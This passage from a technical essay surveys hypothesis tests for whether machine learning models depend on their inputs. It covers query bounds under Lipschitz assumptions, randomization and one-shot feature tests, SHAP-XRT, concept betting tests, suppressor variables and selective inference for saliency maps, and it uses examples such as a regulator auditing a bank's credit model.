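| 5 | 1.0% | 224 | 2.2 trillion |
| 10 | 0.01% | 22,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

For ten features and *L* = 1, the paper gives a rounded figure of 20,000 queries. The problem at the edge also gets worse with this many features. If the output changes only at a corner of the cube, random sampling needs about 22 million queries instead of 22,000. A grid with three values per feature has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points and misses nothing, including changes at the corners.

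Choosing the queries more cleverly cannot remove the exponential growth. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of queries, which is 922 for ten features, *L* = 1 and 90% sensitivity. The large cube holds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 non-overlapping small cubes with sides of 0.02, because two fit along each of its sides. A model can be flat everywhere except for a bump of height 0.01 inside one small cube. If that cube is chosen at random, *n* queries find it with probability at most *n*/1,024. Basing each query on earlier answers does not help, because all the answers are the same until a query hits the bump. The gap between 922 and 22,000 comes mostly from rounding 2.5 cubes per side down to 2. When the cubes fit exactly, the two figures differ by a factor of only about 2.6.

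The bank's claim that a feature is *not* used takes the most queries to check. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) study how many evaluations it takes to find a function's highest value and certify that nothing exceeds it by more than a given margin. On a constant function, the first evaluation finds the highest value, but certifying it takes on the order of (*L*/margin)^*m* evaluations, essentially a grid search, because any unchecked region could contain a higher value. On a function that varies, the algorithm can skip regions where the output is too low for the function to peak there, given *L*.

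### Where does L come from?

All of these query counts require the regulator to know *L* or an upper limit on it. As Bachoc and colleagues say, the exact constant is rarely known in practice. If the regulator assumes that *L* is 1 when it is really 100, her five queries have a guaranteed sensitivity of 2% instead of 92%. Her specificity is still 1, so a changed output still proves dependence, but she can no longer conclude anything from unchanged outputs.

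She cannot get a safe value for *L* from queries alone. The steepest slope between any two points she has sampled is only a lower limit on *L*, because the slope may be steeper between points she hasn't sampled. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) constructs a lower confidence bound for *L* and states that an upper bound cannot be estimated without sampling every possible input.

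Someone with access to the weights can get an upper limit on *L* by multiplying together the Lipschitz constants of the layers, but *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this limit as significantly loose. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing *L* exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no algorithm is likely to do it efficiently for every network. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating *L* to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard for networks with three layers.

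Developers can instead train a network to have a low limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for small image classifiers and for transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. One image classifier had a limit of 15.2 and was as accurate as an ordinary one with a limit of 7,618.8. The number of queries needed to test one feature directly grows roughly in proportion to *L*, so the constrained classifier would need about 500 times fewer. Combining a low limit with high accuracy was much harder for language. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. When Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline's accuracy, the limit rose to 10²⁶⁴. They also found that the network's activations on real text were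 far from the worst case this limit allows, so the true constant may be much smaller, but nobody can plan a test on that basis. The attention components in standard transformers prevent them from having any finite global limit.

Even the true *L* can be misleadingly large. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that one pair of points can make *L* arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

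The regulator can avoid *L* by changing her alternative hypothesis. The theorem uses *L* only to turn "the output differs by *e* somewhere" into "the output differs on at least a fraction 2*e*/(*Ld*) of the range". If she instead aims to detect changes affecting a fraction *p* of the inputs she samples, the sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, however abrupt the model is and however many features she changes. Her postcode test worked this way. A decision that jumps from approval to refusal has no finite *L*, yet 230 random pairs are enough to detect a flip rate of 1% with 90% probability. But she gives up any guarantee about strong effects on rarer inputs, which could include the few applicants she worries about most.

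### Cheaper tests under stronger assumptions

Measuring dependence on average also lets us test claims about models with very many inputs. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that a function depends on at most *k* of its inputs. The alternative is that its outputs differ by at least ε on average from those of every such function, when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. The test needs roughly *k* log *k*/ε queries, regardless of the total number of inputs.

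The test sorts the inputs at random into about *k*² groups, so that *k* influential inputs will probably land in different groups. It then looks for groups that affect the output and repeatedly splits each one to isolate an influential input. If it finds more than *k* influential inputs, it rejects the null. It never rejects a true null, provided the model's outputs are precise enough, and it rejects a false one with probability at least two thirds. Five independent repetitions bring the type II error rate to at most about 0.4%. If the bank says its model uses only 5 of 200 inputs, the regulator could check whether that is approximately true without testing each input separately.

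This avoids needing exponentially many queries because a small bump in a tiny cube hardly affects an average. Arora and colleagues must assume a limit on the size of the outputs, since a tall enough spike could shift the average and still be missed by every query. They also prove that any such test needs a number of queries at least proportional to the larger of *k* and 1/ε.

*Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing* (2025) evaluates a function at a default point, changes a group of inputs together and compares the results. If exactly one of 1,000 inputs matters, halving the group each time finds it in about ten steps. If several inputs matter, their effects can cancel out when they are changed together.

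Another useful assumption is that the model is monotone, for instance that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. For such models, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest set of features whose joint change flips a yes-or-no decision. Checking every set of three among 1,000 features would mean trying about 166 million sets. The algorithm instead follows the applicant's path through a decision tree equivalent to the model, and builds only the branches close to that path. The number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features. It also grows exponentially with the size of the set, which Blanc and colleagues prove is unavoidable. The base of the exponential is the largest number of features that can each flip the decision alone at any one input, which is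 often far smaller than the total number of features.

For large language models, *SPEX* (2025) assumes that a small number of interactions between words drive the output. It masks many subsets of the words and fits a formula with a few terms, each involving a small set of words. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds the assumption that when several words interact, smaller subsets of them usually do too. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that ProxySPEX achieves similar faithfulness with a tenth of the model calls. Faithfulness measures how well the fitted formula predicts the model's output. It doesn't give an error rate for the claim that a particular interaction exists, so these methods are better for finding candidates to test directly.

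### Inputs that could not occur

Researchers who study the world rather than a model can't run these tests. *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (2025) gives the example of finding out which entries in a medical record determine whether a patient has a disease. A researcher can't make up a patient and see whether the disease appears, so only existing records are available. The regulator can have the bank's model score any applicant she makes up, but her test then has the same problem as shuffled data, because some of those applicants could not exist.

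*CAFÉ* (2025) tries to keep the changed inputs plausible. It is a test for machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of some data or feature from a trained model. The tester supplies a causal graph showing which features affect which others. When the test changes the target feature, it also updates the features that depend on it and preserves whatever was unusual about the individual. For example, moving an applicant to another postcode would also change the value of his house. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of value pairs the tester compares.

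But this changes the null hypothesis. A model that never receives the postcode but uses house value would pass the regulator's original test and fail this one. *CAFÉ* can separate the two kinds of influence to some extent by passing the change along one chosen path in the graph. The result still depends on the graph. If the tester has drawn it wrongly, the new applicants may be no more realistic than the old ones.

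## Can important inputs be selected at a known rate of false discoveries?

A model with hundreds of inputs requires hundreds of tests. The regulator would like a list of the inputs that mattered for a decision, with a known limit on what share of the list is wrong. Burns and colleagues propose two tests for this. Both replace an input's value with random draws that are plausible given the applicant's other inputs, so they should create fewer impossible applicants than shuffling does.

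### The Interpretability Randomization Test

Suppose an applicant has an approval score of 0.80 and a regulator wants to know whether her debt raised it. The regulator draws 99 other debts that someone with the same income, job and postcode might have, and reruns the model with each. If three of the 99 scores are at least 0.80, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The regulator repeats this for every other feature and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values to decide which features to report. This controls the false discovery rate if the procedure's conditions hold.

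The null hypothesis is that the applicant's score comes from a distribution no higher than that of the scores after replacement. If the model ignores debt, all 99 replacement scores equal the original 0.80 and the p-value is 1, so the test never reports a feature the model ignores.

However, the test can easily miss a feature the model uses, because it detects only unusual values that led to unusual scores. Suppose the replacement debts follow exactly the distribution of debt among similar past applicants. A randomly chosen past applicant's own debt is then one more draw from that distribution, and her score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The test therefore reports debt for at most 5% of applicants at a threshold of 0.05, even if the model uses no other feature.

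Burns and colleagues therefore let the tester choose a replacement distribution that is "uninformative" but still plausible. In a photograph, they replace an object with generated background. A rejection means that the model's output is higher with the object than it would usually be with background in its place.

### The One-Shot Feature Test

Generating thousands of replacements for each part of an image takes a lot of computation. The One-Shot Feature Test draws only one replacement per feature and records the difference *z* between the original output and the new one. Under the null hypothesis, the two outputs have the same distribution, so *z* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false findings.

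The test reports every feature with *z* at or above a threshold *z*\*, which is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of features with z ≤ −z\*) / (number of features with z ≥ z\*) ≤ desired FDR.

For example, if 12 features have differences of at least 0.3 and one has a difference of −0.3 or lower, the ratio is (1 + 1)/12, or about 17%. At a desired FDR of 20%, the test can report all 12. This rule comes from the knockoff method for selecting variables, which researchers have also applied to SAE latents.

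Because of the 1 in the numerator, the test selects either no features or at least five at an FDR of 20%, and either none or at least 20 at 5%. An image divided into four patches therefore can't yield any findings by itself, so the tester has to pool patches from many images. Pooling weakens the guarantee. Burns and colleagues prove that the FDR stays below the desired level if all the differences are independent. If only the images are independent, and each has up to *N* patches, the proven limit is *N* times that level.

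### How well do the tests perform?

Burns and colleagues measured error rates on synthetic data, so they knew which null hypotheses were true. They drew each feature with 30% probability from a normal distribution centred on 4, and otherwise from a baseline distribution, which they also used for the replacements. In one version the features were independent, and in the other each feature's baseline distribution depended on the features before it.

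They tested two models. One was a neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other had 100 features in 50 pairs, and its output rose only when both members of a pair were at least 3 in absolute value. These are the results for the one-sided tests at a desired FDR of 20%:

| Features | Model | Randomization test: FDR | Power | One-shot test: FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
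| Independent | Neural network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Independent | Pairs | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |
| Correlated | Pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The FDR was close to or below 20% in every row, but this means little in the last row because the tests found almost nothing. The small number of draws probably contributed to the randomization test's low power in the second row. With 100 replacements, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejects nothing unless about 5% of all features reach that minimum. I estimate from the design that only about 8% of the features in this model truly mattered.

 

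Burns and colleagues compared the tests with six other methods, including LIME and SHAP. These methods only rank features, so Burns and colleagues gave each one the best possible cutoff at every FDR. The six methods still had lower power than the tests in most settings. The exception was the neural network with independent features, where the best of the six did about as well.

The comparison does favour the new tests in another way, because their own null hypothesis defines which features count as important. The neural network adds up all 25 features for every input, but a feature counted as important only if its value came from the distribution centred on 4. LIME and SHAP were not designed to detect which distribution a value came from.

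The same applies to a photograph of two impalas, in which LIME selected the left one and the one-shot test selected the right one. Replacing the right impala with background greatly reduced the predicted probability of "impala", while replacing the left one barely changed it. This is good evidence about the effect of replacement, but the one-shot test also defines importance in terms of replacement.

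On 50 photographs, the one-shot test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches at a target FDR of 20%. The proven limit on the FDR gives no useful guarantee here, because 222 patches in 50 images means at least one image has five or more, and five times 20% is 100%. The real FDR may well be near 20%, as it was in the simulations, but this can't be checked because nobody knows which patches the classifier depends on. The results were also somewhat sensitive to the exact patches. When Burns and colleagues shifted the automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each direction, the overlap between the selections averaged 75%, measured as the patches selected both times divided by those selected at least once.

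The tester must also choose the patches before seeing how the model responds to them. If a saliency map was used to choose a region, the p-value for that region must be corrected for the selection.

### Two correlated features

Suppose a model adds an applicant's income to her credit limit, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One applicant has an income of 2 and a credit limit of 1.8, the average limit for people with her income.

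Replacement limits drawn from people with the same income have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Half of them are higher than the applicant's own limit of 1.8, so the p-value is about 0.5. If the regulator ignores the correlation with income and draws limits from all applicants, only 3.6% are at least 1.8, so the p-value is 0.036 and she wrongly reports the credit limit as important in its own right.

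This would happen to about 64% of applicants with an income of 2, instead of the intended 5%. It would almost never happen to people with average or low incomes. The rate across all applicants would still be 5%, so a check of the overall type I error would miss the problem. The false findings occur mainly where income is unusually high, so the regulator would report two causes when there is only one.

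Tests on the bank's records have a similar problem. Suppose a repayment score has a correlation of 0.5 with income and is unrelated to credit limit once income is known. Credit limit and the repayment score then have a correlation of 0.45. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the credit limits, would find this correlation significant in more than 99% of samples of 100 borrowers. The two are associated, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that credit limit adds information beyond income.

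The conditional randomization test, introduced by Candès and colleagues, solves this by giving each borrower a new credit limit drawn from people with the same income. The simulated limits also correlate with repayment, at about 0.45, so the real correlation no longer stands out. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains that this test needs no assumptions about how repayment depends on the features. It does need the distribution of each feature given the others.

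### Shapley values as collections of tests

A SHAP score is an average of terms, such as the 0.20 and 0.15 for income in the earlier example. Each term is the change in the model's average output when one more feature takes its actual value. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) turns each term into a hypothesis test.

For a feature *j* and a set *C* of other features, the null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether we fix only the features in *C* or fix *j* as well. In both cases, we draw the remaining features from their distribution given the fixed ones. To test this, we draw one output with *j* also fixed and *K* outputs with only *C* fixed, and calculate the p-value from the first output's rank, as in the randomization test. If *C* contains every feature except *j*, the two tests are the same.

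Teneggi and colleagues prove that if a term of the Shapley value equals γ and outputs lie between 0 and 1, then

average p-value ≤ 1 − γ × K/(K + 1),

where the average is over the random draws. For γ = 0.20, the limit is about 0.80, which is no evidence of anything. To push the limit below 0.05, a single feature would have to raise the average output by more than 0.95. The result also works in the other direction. If γ is below about −0.22, the average p-value is above 0.05, because the test looks only for increases.

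A feature's whole Shapley value corresponds to a broader null hypothesis, that fixing the feature makes no difference for any set *C*. Twice the weighted average of the individual p-values is a valid p-value for this null, and its average is at most about 2 × (1 − Shapley value). The Shapley value therefore has to be at least about 0.975 to guarantee an average p-value of 0.05 or less. With 20 features, each feature also requires testing 524,288 sets.

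An experiment on blood smears shows how much this can miss. Teneggi and colleagues trained a network to detect malaria-infected cells and divided each image into quadrants. When only one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its tests rejected. When two quadrants contained infected cells, each scored about 0.5, because either one was enough for a positive result. Half of each infected quadrant's tests still rejected, the ones in which the other infected quadrant was hidden. But a score of 0.5 gives a limit of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for the broad null, which is no evidence against that null even though it is clearly false.

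The link between the score and the p-value also depends on how many outputs the tester averages. If she compares averages of very many outputs, any positive term gives the smallest possible p-value. A contribution of 0.001 then gets the same p-value as one of 0.9. The p-value shows whether there is an effect, but the tester still needs the size of the term to judge whether the effect matters.

Rejecting one of these nulls does not always mean that the model uses the feature. We draw the missing features from applicants who resemble this one, so a credit limit that the model does not use can still shift the output through its correlation with income. Holding all the other features fixed prevents this.

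### Betting on concepts

A doctor may care less about individual pixels than about whether a model responded to the size of a lung nodule. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests the importance of such concepts. It uses vision-language models, which represent images and text as lists of numbers in a shared space. Comparing an image's numbers with those for a word such as "stripes" gives a score for how much of the concept the image contains.

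The simplest null hypothesis is that, across images, the model's output for a class is independent of a concept's score. A stricter version is that the two are independent given the other concepts' scores. For example, the score for "stick" may be associated with the output for "dog" but add no information once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known. A third version concerns a single image.

Instead of calculating a p-value at the end, Teneggi and Sulam bet against the null as the data arrive. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each round changes it by the rule

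new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff),

where the stake and the payoff both lie between −1 and 1. For the simplest null, each round takes two images and swaps their concept scores. The payoff is positive if the real pairings of output and concept look more dependent than the swapped ones, judging by the images seen so far. If the null is true, swapping makes no systematic difference and the average payoff is zero.

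The test rejects the null when wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, the probability of ever reaching 20 from a start of 1 is at most 5%, so the tester can check after every round and stop whenever she likes. Checking repeatedly like this with ordinary p-values would inflate the type I error rate. With a stake of 0.5 and a steady payoff of 0.4, wealth grows by 20% a round and the test rejects after 17 rounds.

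Stronger dependence usually leads to faster rejection, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject, though they had no theoretical guarantee for these times. To control the false discovery rate at 5% among 20 concepts, they require a wealth of 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second, 133 for the third and so on. This controls the rate however the tests depend on one another.

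Teneggi and Sulam checked the type I error with a network trained to count coloured digits in artificial images. The number of red threes was independent of the number of blue twos, and the test rarely rejected independence between the network's count of red threes and the number of blue twos. It did detect a dependence between the network's count and the number of green fives, which was correlated with the number of red threes in the data. They contrast this with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential pixels, which marked only the red threes. But a network that counts red threes perfectly and ignores green fives would give the same test result, because its counts would still be correlated with the number of green fives.

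The evidence from real photographs is harder to interpret. For each of ten animal classes, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes that the animal has and ten that it lacks, then compared each method's top ten with the attributes present. The simplest test scored 0.65 on average, the stricter one 0.57, and an existing method based on a linear model 0.53. Choosing ten of the 20 at random would score 0.50. The scores also don't measure the tests' error rates, because a model may ignore an attribute that is present or treat a missing one as evidence against a class.

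### When the distribution is only approximate

The stricter concept test, SHAP-XRT and the conditional randomization test all rely on the distribution of some features given others, which researchers usually have to estimate. These tests need some assumptions because, as Berrett and colleagues explain, Shah and Peters proved that for continuous data, no conditional independence test can control its type I error under every possible null and still do better than guessing against any alternative.

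Berrett and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong estimate:

type I error ≤ chosen threshold + total variation distance.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to any event. It applies to the whole simulated sample, so the effect of a small error grows with the number of observations. Suppose the true distribution is normal, and the estimate has the right standard deviation but its mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. For one observation, the distance is about 0.04, so a 5% test has a type I error of at most 9%. For 50 observations the limit is 33%, and for 400 it is 73%. Testing more observations therefore weakens the guarantee unless the estimate also improves.

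The conditional randomization test comes close to this limit if the tester uses the statistic most sensitive to the error, but ordinary statistics often do better. In simulations with 50 observations and 20 other features, Berrett and colleagues estimated the distribution from separate data without labels. The type I error was near 5% once the unlabeled sample was larger than the labeled one. *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation* (2020) reports that the type I error stayed below its intended level when the tester treated counts as normally distributed, with only the mean and variance correct.

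Assuming a straight-line relationship between the features when the true one was curved did more harm, raising the type I error well above 5%. Berrett and colleagues reduced this increase with a conditional permutation test, which rearranges the observed values instead of generating new ones and is more likely to choose plausible arrangements. The permutation test had slightly less power.

For images, the formal limit is unlikely to be useful. If a detector can tell generated patches from real ones 90% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 0.8. The practical concern is whether flaws in the generated patches affect the output of the model under test. In one case Burns and colleagues found, their test selected a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an airship because the unrealistic replacement lowered the predicted probability of "airship" from 0.97 to 0.81. They noticed the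 mistake by looking at the replacement, which is much harder to do with a table of gene activity.

### Suppressor variables

Even with the right distribution, a test can select a feature that is unrelated to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the effect of age from blood pressure. Age is then a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction without being predictive by itself.

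*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two features. The first is the label, −1 or 1, plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label perfectly. If the noise has a variance of 1, shuffling the second feature raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling the first raises it to 4. Shuffling therefore makes the noise look half as important as the only feature that carries information about the label on its own. Wilming and colleagues found that most of the popular methods they studied also give non-zero importance to suppressors, such as the noise feature here.

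Whether this is a false positive depends on the null hypothesis. The table compares age in the disease example with the credit limit of a bank whose model, like repayment itself, depends only on income:

| Null hypothesis | Age (suppressor) | Credit limit (correlated with income) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only this input does not change the output | False | True |
| The output is independent of the feature across people | True | False |
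| The label is independent of the feature | True | False |
| The label is independent of the feature, given the other features | False | True |

The entries for age assume that the model completely removes the effect of age. Selecting age would then be correct for a conditional randomization test but an error for a marginal test. Haufe and colleagues argue that the third null must be false for most uses of attribution, such as scientific discovery or a doctor's check that the model relies on sensible symptoms. The model depends on age, but a scientist who concluded that age is a risk factor would be wrong.

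They also question whether a model like this "uses" age at all. When a person grows older, her blood pressure rises too, and the model's output stays the same. But if a tester changes only the age in her file, the output changes. A regulator checking whether age enters the calculation should change only the age.

One remedy for linear models is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. This gives age a score of zero. The score would not tell a regulator whether the model ignores age, though, because it is zero for a model that subtracts the effect of age from every prediction. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this score by fitting a linear model near each input and transforming its weights in a similar way. The method reduced false-positive attributions on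 a benchmark with known answers. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice and that the rate may vary greatly between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

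## Is a region highlighted by a saliency map statistically significant?

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how strongly it appears to influence a network's output, and pixels that score above some threshold form a highlighted region. When a map highlights part of a brain scan, a doctor wants to know whether the region reflects more than noise. The tests of Burns and colleagues require the tester to choose the patches before seeing how the model responds, but a highlighted region is derived from the same image the doctor wants to test.

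### Choosing and testing with the same data

Suppose a scan contains only noise. We divide it into 16 patches and measure how much brighter each one is than normal tissue, in standard errors, so that every measurement is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For a patch we picked in advance, a one-sided test at 5% rejects the null hypothesis "this patch is no brighter than normal tissue" if the measurement exceeds 1.645. But if the saliency map highlights the brightest patch and we test that one, the test rejects whenever any of the 16 measurements exceeds 1.645, so its type I error rate is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. With 64 patches, it is 96%.

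Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, quote Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". They simulated pure noise and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate had the highest measurement. The interval contained the true value in only 0.85% of datasets. When the real differences between candidates were large, coverage was close to 90%, because the same candidate nearly always had the highest measurement.

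A researcher who picks a circuit and scores it on the same inputs runs the same risk, but she can usually collect new inputs. A saliency map explains one particular input, so there is no second dataset for the test, as Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*.

The Bonferroni correction works well for 16 patches, where it raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.73 standard errors. But a saliency map can highlight any set of pixels, and an image with *n* pixels has 2^*n* such sets. Even for an image of 16 by 16 pixels, the correction multiplies the p-value by about 10^77, so a region would have to differ from normal tissue by about 19 standard errors to be significant.

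### Selective inference

Selective inference compares the measurement only with those the region could have had and still been selected. Suppose the brightest patch measures 2.3 and the second brightest 1.9. If we hold the other 15 patches fixed, the map picks this patch only when it measures more than 1.9. The p-value is therefore

P(Z ≥ 2.3) / P(Z ≥ 1.9) = 0.0107 / 0.0287 = 0.37,

where *Z* is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The ordinary test would give 0.011. To be significant at 5%, the patch would have to measure at least 2.98.

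Conditioning on the selection can greatly reduce power. If the two brightest patches measure 5.0 and 4.9, the p-value for the brightest is 0.60, although noise almost never produces either value. A Bonferroni correction would easily reject the null. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning sometimes removes nearly all power, but they still generally prefer it. They simulated one candidate with a real effect of four standard errors among others with no effect. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the selected candidate contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

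### The calculation for a neural network

*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) applies this idea to convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier. Its saliency method, class activation mapping, applies the classifier's weights for one class to the activations at each position in a late layer. The test compares the highlighted region with the same region of a reference image, such as a healthy person's scan. It treats each image as an unknown fixed signal plus random noise, and the null hypothesis is that the average signal in the region is the same in both images. A second version uses the stricter null that every pixel in the region has the same signal in both images, so it can detect a difference in pattern that leaves the average unchanged.

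The p-value depends on which other images would have produced the same region. Miwa and colleagues hold everything about the two images fixed except *z*, the difference in average brightness. Raising *z* brightens every pixel of the region equally in the patient's scan and darkens the same pixels in the reference. Instead of searching through all possible images, they search along a line for the values of *z* at which the map highlights exactly the same region.

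An exact search is possible because the network's basic operations are piecewise linear. If we plot a pixel's saliency score against *z*, the graph is made up of straight segments. If the score on one segment is *kz* + *c*, it crosses the threshold *t* at *z* = (*t* − *c*)/*k*. Solving this for every pixel and segment gives the exact intervals of *z* that produce the observed region. The software tracks where each layer changes from one segment to the next, so the user doesn't have to derive the conditions for each new network.

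For example, suppose the observed *z* is 2.5 standard errors, and the map highlights the same region whenever *z* is between −1 and 0.5 or between 2 and 3. A draw from the standard normal distribution lands in one of these intervals with probability 0.554, and between 2.5 and 3 with probability 0.0049. The p-value is 0.0049/0.554, or 0.009.

An older shortcut, which statisticians call over-conditioning, also requires every unit in the network to stay on or off as it was for the original image. This might leave only the interval from 2 to 3, which gives a p-value of 0.23. The shortcut still controls the type I error, but it has less power because it discards images that would have led to the same region.

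### Error rates and power

Miwa and colleagues tested their method on pure-noise images of 64 to 4,096 pixels, with 1,000 images of each size. The ordinary test's false positive rate exceeded 5%, while the selective test, over-conditioning and Bonferroni all controlled it. On images with a real signal, the selective test had the highest power and Bonferroni the lowest. For one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.78. For one with a tumour, the selective p-value was about 0.0002.

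A study of tissue slides gives rejection rates on real data. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, used a network that learns only whether a whole slide contains cancer and gives each patch of the slide an attention score. They tested every patch that scored above the top 5% of a separate set of normal patches. For each one, they found the three most similar patches among 1,009 from other normal slides and used the most central of the three for comparison. The null hypothesis was that the two patches had the same underlying signal. These are the shares of patches for which each test rejected it:

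| Highlighted patches | Selective test | Over-conditioning | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 from normal slides | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,962 from tumour slides | 57.0% | 46.8% | 11.7% |

The two rows only approximate the type I error and the power, because nobody knows which pairs of patches have the same signal. A highlighted patch on a tumour slide may contain normal tissue.

In simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues, the ordinary test rejected true nulls too rarely, less than 5% of the time, when the highlighting threshold was lenient, because choosing a similar patch for comparison makes the difference smaller. When they raised the threshold so that only about one normal patch in 10,000 would pass, the ordinary test rejected true nulls far too often. The selective test's rejection rate stayed close to 5% in both cases.

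### Graphs and transformers

Nishino and colleagues extend the method to graph neural networks, which take a set of linked nodes as input. Their example is a recording of brain activity from 28 sensors, divided into ten time segments, with one node for each segment from each sensor, or 280 in total. They compare the average signal in the high-scoring nodes with that in the low-scoring ones and ignore those in between. Each node can therefore be in one of three groups, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 3^280. In simulations, the ordinary test again rejected true nulls too often, Bonferroni almost never did, and the selective test had the highest power.

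Transformers are harder because their attention weights change nonlinearly with the input, so we can't find where they cross the threshold by solving linear equations. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, search the line in small steps instead. If a pixel's attention score is 0.1 above the threshold and can change by at most 1 per unit of *z*, it can't cross the threshold within a step of 0.1. The p-value becomes exact as the smallest allowed step shrinks to zero, if the limit on the rate of change is correct. They use a rule of thumb for this limit, so the guarantee is only approximate.

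The null hypothesis is that the average signal is the same inside and outside the highlighted region. On pure noise, the selective test and the Bonferroni correction kept the type I error rate under 5%, while the ordinary test and a permutation test did not. The selective test had much higher power than Bonferroni. For a brain scan without a tumour, the p-value was 0.000 with the ordinary test and 0.801 with the selective test. *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to time series.

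### Computing cost

The exact search requires a new calculation for every straight piece along the line, and larger networks and inputs have more pieces. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by calculating the highest and lowest p-values that the unsearched parts of the line could still produce. In the earlier example, suppose the search has covered only the values from −1 to 3. The p-value must be between 0.007 and 0.022 whatever the rest of the line contains, so the tester can reject the null at 5% and stop searching.

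Large inputs also cause numerical problems for tests that compare every number in two inputs. Hashimoto and colleagues had to average the 1,536 numbers describing each patch down to 192 before they could calculate reliable p-values.

### What counts as noise?

The proofs assume that the noise is normally distributed with a known variance. The type I error rate stayed close to 5% when Nishino and colleagues tried five other families of distributions, including skewed and heavy-tailed ones, and when they estimated the variance from the data being tested. But these were moderate departures from the assumptions in simulated data. In the example with 16 patches, the threshold of 2.98 would give a type I error rate of 13% if the standard deviation of the noise were 25% larger than we assumed.

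Correlated noise can distort the results more. Miwa and colleagues assume that noise is independent across pixels. If a region has 100 pixels and the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the region's average is 2.4 times what it would be if the noise were independent. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level that assumes independence would then reject a true null hypothesis 42% of the time, even for a region chosen in advance. The tests for graphs and transformers allow for correlated noise, but the tester has to know or estimate the correlations.

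The tester must also decide which differences to treat as noise. No two healthy brains have the same anatomy, so the null hypothesis that a region has the same average signal in two people's scans is almost always false. If "noise" means only the scanner's measurement error, then with a precise enough scanner the test would reject for nearly every healthy patient. Comparing the inside of a region with the outside doesn't solve this, because a healthy brain contains both lighter and darker tissue. Hashimoto and colleagues instead estimate the noise from how much patches vary within a normal slide. A rejection then means the patch differs from the comparison patch by more than this variation would explain, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know.

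### Does the decision depend on the region?

None of these null hypotheses is about the network's decision. The network picks the region, and the test then assesses the signal in the input. In a vision transformer, the attention map does not depend on the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a diagnosis. If we replaced that layer with one that outputs "tumour" for every scan, the p-value would stay the same. Different attention patterns can also lead to identical or nearly identical predictions, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

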